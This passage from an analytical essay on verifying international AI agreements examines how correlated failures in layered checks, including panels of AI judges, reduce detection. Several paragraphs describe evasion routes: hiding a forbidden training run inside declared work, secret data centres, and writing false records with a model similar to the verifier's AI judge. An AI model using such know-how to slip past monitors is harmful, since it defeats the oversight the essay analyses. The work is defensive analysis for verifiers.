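Correlation can also make a series of violations worthwhile when a single one is not, which cannot happen when checks are independent. Suppose that ρ is 1/3, and that a state gains 0.8 from each undetected act but loses 1 and has to stop cheating once it is caught. The first act is worth −0.1. But a state that escapes once has a 2/3 chance of escaping again, so the second act is worth 0.2 and the third 0.35. Allowing for the chance of reaching each act, a plan to cheat three times is worth about 0.12. A penalty that only just deters one act is then too small, because the verifier has to deter the whole series.

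The small violation shows the state whether a large one would escape detection only if both test the same weakness. A small job is usually harder to find, so getting away with one may be weak evidence that a run on 21,000 chips would go unnoticed. The state also has to be sure that silence means the inspectors missed the violation. If the verifier sometimes delays its accusation after noticing a minor breach, the state learns less from silence, though the verifier can't safely delay when a violation needs a quick response. Changing methods at unpredictable times has a similar effect, because the state can't learn much about the new method from its experience with the old one.

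### Programs written separately

Nobody knows how large ρ would be for checks on AI training. Researchers in other fields have measured how often supposedly independent safeguards fail together, and one of the best-known experiments concerns software.

Engineers had proposed making critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority answer. This works well only if the teams make different mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases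 to be accepted.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But in 1,255 cases, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. The common faults appeared at both universities, so shared teaching can't be the whole explanation. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the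 same mistake. Two inspection teams that never communicate could miss the same clever disguise for the same reason.

Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with short programs, and said the result might not extend to others. They claimed that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it.

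A recent repetition supports both parts of their conclusion. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case test. When these were run on a million cases, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

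Majority voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed 387 times in the million cases, and a group of three that voted failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Programmers who assumed independence would have expected an improvement of several hundredfold or more and got only a threefold one.

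### Pumps and screens in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers call this problem common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables two or more components at about the same time. A reactor may rely on a second pump if the first fails to start, so American regulators keep a database of common-cause failures.

*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates that in a pair of similar components, about 2 percent of failure events involve both because of a shared cause. Data from 1991 to 2005 had put the share at 4 percent. In a group of three, about 0.5 percent of events involve all three.

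These small percentages matter because independent double failures are so rare. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together once in a million attempts. If 2 percent of failure events involve both pumps, about 4 percent of each pump's failures coincide with the other's, because each of the other events involves only one pump. Both then fail about once in 25,000 attempts, 40 times the independent rate, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.04.

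Some equipment is much more prone to failing together. Travelling screens filter debris from a plant's cooling water, and one load of debris can clog both screens of a pair. Under extreme environmental conditions, 15 percent of their failure events involve both screens, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.27. Components that face the same outside stress seem especially likely to fail together. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that the shared portion of failures was two to three times the general figure when the cause was environmental.

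The record also shows that people can reduce shared failures. Common-cause events in the American database fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. The main defences Ma and Kvarfordt list include better maintenance, closer monitoring and different types of equipment. But engineers could work on the causes because they had hundreds of recorded events to study. A verifier of AI agreements would start with none and would never learn of the most important failures.

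A second difference is that these are accidents, whereas a state planning a violation would look for weaknesses that the checks share. Correlations from accidents therefore probably understate those a verifier would face.

### AI models as inspectors

Some proposals would have AI systems do part of the checking. Scher's list of mechanisms includes AI systems that review a laboratory's code, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could evaluate models without revealing their secrets. A cautious verifier might run models from several companies over the same records, hoping that one would notice what another missed.

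Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one data set, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked at random. In another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

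*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. It also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A state could presumably exploit this by using a model similar to the verifier's to write its false records.

The clearest figures for a panel of judges come from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong about a third of the time, and the average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes,

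k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes for the nine judges. However many models join the panel, the formula never exceeds 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items and all nine were right on 290. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. The beta-binomial model, with only two parameters (Kohli's correlation and the average error rate of 32 percent), gives about 47 items with all nine wrong and 288 with all nine right. It describes this panel very well, at least at the extremes.

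If ten checks on the training run had the same correlation as the judges and caught a violation 50 percent of the time on average, all ten would miss about 12 percent of the time, roughly as often as three independent checks would. Three is slightly more than the 2.2 independent votes that Kohli's formula gives for ten judges, because the formula measures the precision of an average vote, whereas an inspector needs only one check to succeed.

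*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but models that shared a mistake outvoted those that were right. A verifier using a panel of models could instead follow up every alarm from any of them, if it had an easy and reliable way to confirm one, such as reading the fingerprints on a chip. Otherwise, it would get more false alarms than it could handle. In Kohli's test, at least one model was wrong on 71 percent of the items.

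These correlations may not carry over to inspections, because judging sentences is very different from detecting a forged training record. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared errors among AI judges from four leading companies and in a larger set of open models, and it cautions against applying its estimates to panels with a different make-up. The finding that better models share more of their errors is more worrying for a verifier than any single figure, because a verifier would presumably choose the best models available.

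### Whether six layers are independent

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The report argues that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone.

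If each layer had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation and their failures were independent, all six would miss 1 time in 64. But a layer can work without the others and still fail at the same time as they do. Whether the layers fail together depends on what they have in common, and much of that is visible in the report's own account of what each one needs:

| What the layers need | Layers that need it |
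|---|---|
| A site the verifier knows about, where it can install devices | Network taps, sensors |
| Small computing clusters that both sides trust, to analyse the data | Network taps, sensors |
| Tests that recognise disguised code or data | Chip features, network taps, sensors |
| Hardware that nobody has tampered with during manufacture | Chip features, network taps, sensors |
| Staff who know about the violation and might reveal it | Whistleblowers, interviews, part of national intelligence |

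A secret data centre would escape both the taps and the sensors. Chips built to refuse unapproved work could still do so there, but only if the data centre used such chips and the state could not disable the feature. A state that hid a forbidden training run inside permitted work might get past all three technical layers, because each has to compare what the chips did with what the state declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise notes that its two ways of locating chips, physical inspection and location reports from the chips, both rely on a secure supply chain.

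The layers that rely on people share a different weakness. A state that keeps its project small and picks loyal staff reduces the chance of a whistleblower, makes interviews less useful and leaves foreign intelligence services fewer people to recruit. Intelligence services can also break into computers and intercept communications, so they are less likely to fail when the other two layers do.

The technical and human groups have less in common with each other than the layers within each group do. Suppose ρ is 1/3 within each group and the groups are independent. Each group of three then misses with probability 1/4, and both miss 1 time in 16. This deters a gain of up to 15 times the loss, compared with 63 times for six independent layers. If all six layers had a correlation of 1/3, the limit would be 6 times the loss. These figures are only illustrations, since the report gives no detection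 probabilities, but they suggest that "largely independent" may be fair for the two groups and is too generous for the layers inside them.

A verifier could test whether its checks fail independently before relying on that assumption. It could stage mock violations, run each one past every check, and count how many escape them all. With ten checks at ρ = 1/3, about one in eleven would escape, so the chance that none of 50 mock violations escaped would be less than 1 percent. With independent checks, no escapes is by far the most likely result. The trial's value depends on the quality of the mock violations. If the verifier's own staff design them, they will probably not think of the trick that a state's engineers spent two years developing.

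### When correlation helps

Checks can also be correlated in a way that favours the verifier, so that a miss by one makes success by the next more likely. This happens when an inspector never examines the same item twice, because each item ruled out raises the chance that the next one is the violation. With one item missing from a stock of 100, examining 90 different items gives the 90 percent chance of detection calculated earlier, while picking an item at random 90 times, with repeats allowed, gives only 60 percent. If the first visit finds nothing, examining the remaining ten items on a second visit is certain to detect the loss, provided nobody has moved anything in the meantime.

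Correlation among false alarms helps too. In the earlier example, ten independent checks, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, gave a complying state a 40 percent chance of at least one false accusation. If the false alarms have a correlation of 1/3, that chance falls to about 19 percent, because they tend to occur together. So a verifier wants checks whose false alarms coincide but whose missed violations do not.

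A verifier can make its checks less likely to fail together by pairing methods with opposite weaknesses. Suppose a state can hide its training run in one of two ways. Method A detects the first way 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, and method B does the reverse. Either way, both methods miss the run only 9 percent of the time. If both methods had A's rates, each would have the same average detection rate as before, but a state that chose the second way would escape both 81 percent of the time.

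Hiding a project from machines may also make it easier for people to expose. A state needs engineers to fool chips, taps and sensors, and each of them could talk. In the earlier example of a secret project with 200 staff, adding 100 people to deceive the sensors would raise the chance of at least one report from 87 to 95 percent. The state could avoid this by giving the extra engineers a false explanation of their work, so the increase depends on how many of them would have to know what they were hiding.
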